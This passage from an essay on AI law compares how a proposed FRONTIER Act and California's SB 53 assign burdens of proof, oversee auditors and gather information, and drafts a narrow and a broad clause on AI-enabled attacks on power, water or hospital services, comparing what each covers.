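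The typical failure is a burden of justification that nobody can meet. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own. Applied strictly, their rule could halt much of the work on advanced AI. To avoid this, a regulator might start accepting weak justifications, which would make the statement of assumptions a formality.

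The FRONTIER Act splits the burden of proof between the developer and the government. A very large developer would have to satisfy its auditor that it had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. But if the government ordered the developer to stop, the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. This makes an unjustified halt less likely, but officials would have to prove a danger that the developer understands better than they do.

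### One clause, written two ways

A legislature worried about attacks on essential services might begin with this rule:

*Before offering the public a large language model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, its developer must test whether the model's written answers would enable a person without specialist training to disable a power or water network.*

The clause assumes a particular technique, a minimum size, a public release and a human attacker who reads the answers. A version without those assumptions might be:

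*Nobody may use an AI system, or give others access to it, without reasonable grounds, recorded beforehand, to believe that it does not materially increase the risk of a serious attack on an essential service. This applies whether the system acts alone, with other software or at a person's direction.*

An attack would be defined as serious if it cut off power, water or hospital care to more than 10,000 people for more than a day.

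| System | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot above the threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Small model trained to imitate that chatbot | Not covered | Covered |
| Large model that only the developer's staff use | Not covered | Covered |
| Public agent, built on a large language model, that breaks into networks itself | Covered, but only its written answers need testing | Covered |
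| Future system that is not a language model | Not covered | Covered |
| Student's spam filter | Not covered | Covered, though harmless |

The second version covers every dangerous system in the table, but it is much harder to apply. Developers can work out before training whether the first version requires them to run the test. Suppose instead that the second version applies, and a system cuts the time a skilled attacker needs from ten weeks to eight. One lawyer could argue that this materially increases the risk because attackers can make more attempts. Another could argue that it doesn't, because skilled attackers would have succeeded anyway and defenders can use the same system to find the flaws first. A court might not settle the question until years after the release.

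That is the strongest objection to broad wording, since people should be able to find out what a law forbids before they break it. A further clause can restore much of the lost certainty:

*The regulator must publish tests and exemptions and update them at least every six months. A developer whose system passes the current tests, or is exempt, complies with this rule unless the developer knows of a danger that the tests do not measure.*

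The student can now rely on an exemption, and most companies can rely on a test. Like the first version, the tests will be designed around current models, but officials can replace them in months without changing the statute. But if officials miss their deadline, developers could keep using old tests for new systems. The legislature could prevent this by making each test expire after a year, which would leave the general duty in force.

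The words "unless the developer knows" leave some uncertainty. They prevent a developer that discovers a new danger from ignoring it until the next update, but they also give developers a reason not to look for dangers. The legislature could add dangers that a careful developer would have found, but lawyers would then argue about what a careful developer does.

### Whether regulators can use these powers

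All of these tools depend on officials who understand the models and can get information about them. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors. It would also require an annual report to Congress on whether there were enough auditors, which suggests the drafters expected a shortage.

Licensed auditors would reduce the number of experts the government had to hire. The bill usefully requires applicants for a licence to explain how their tests will keep up with the technology, and an auditor could lose its licence if new developments made its methods obsolete. But the companies would choose their own auditors, who might be lenient to keep a client. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, yet it also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would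 be the main penalty for careless work.

California's officials would find it harder to check what companies tell them. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, but SB 53 gives no state agency the right to test a model. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. The law protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. Such an employee may be the only source of information outside the company's control about a model it has not released.
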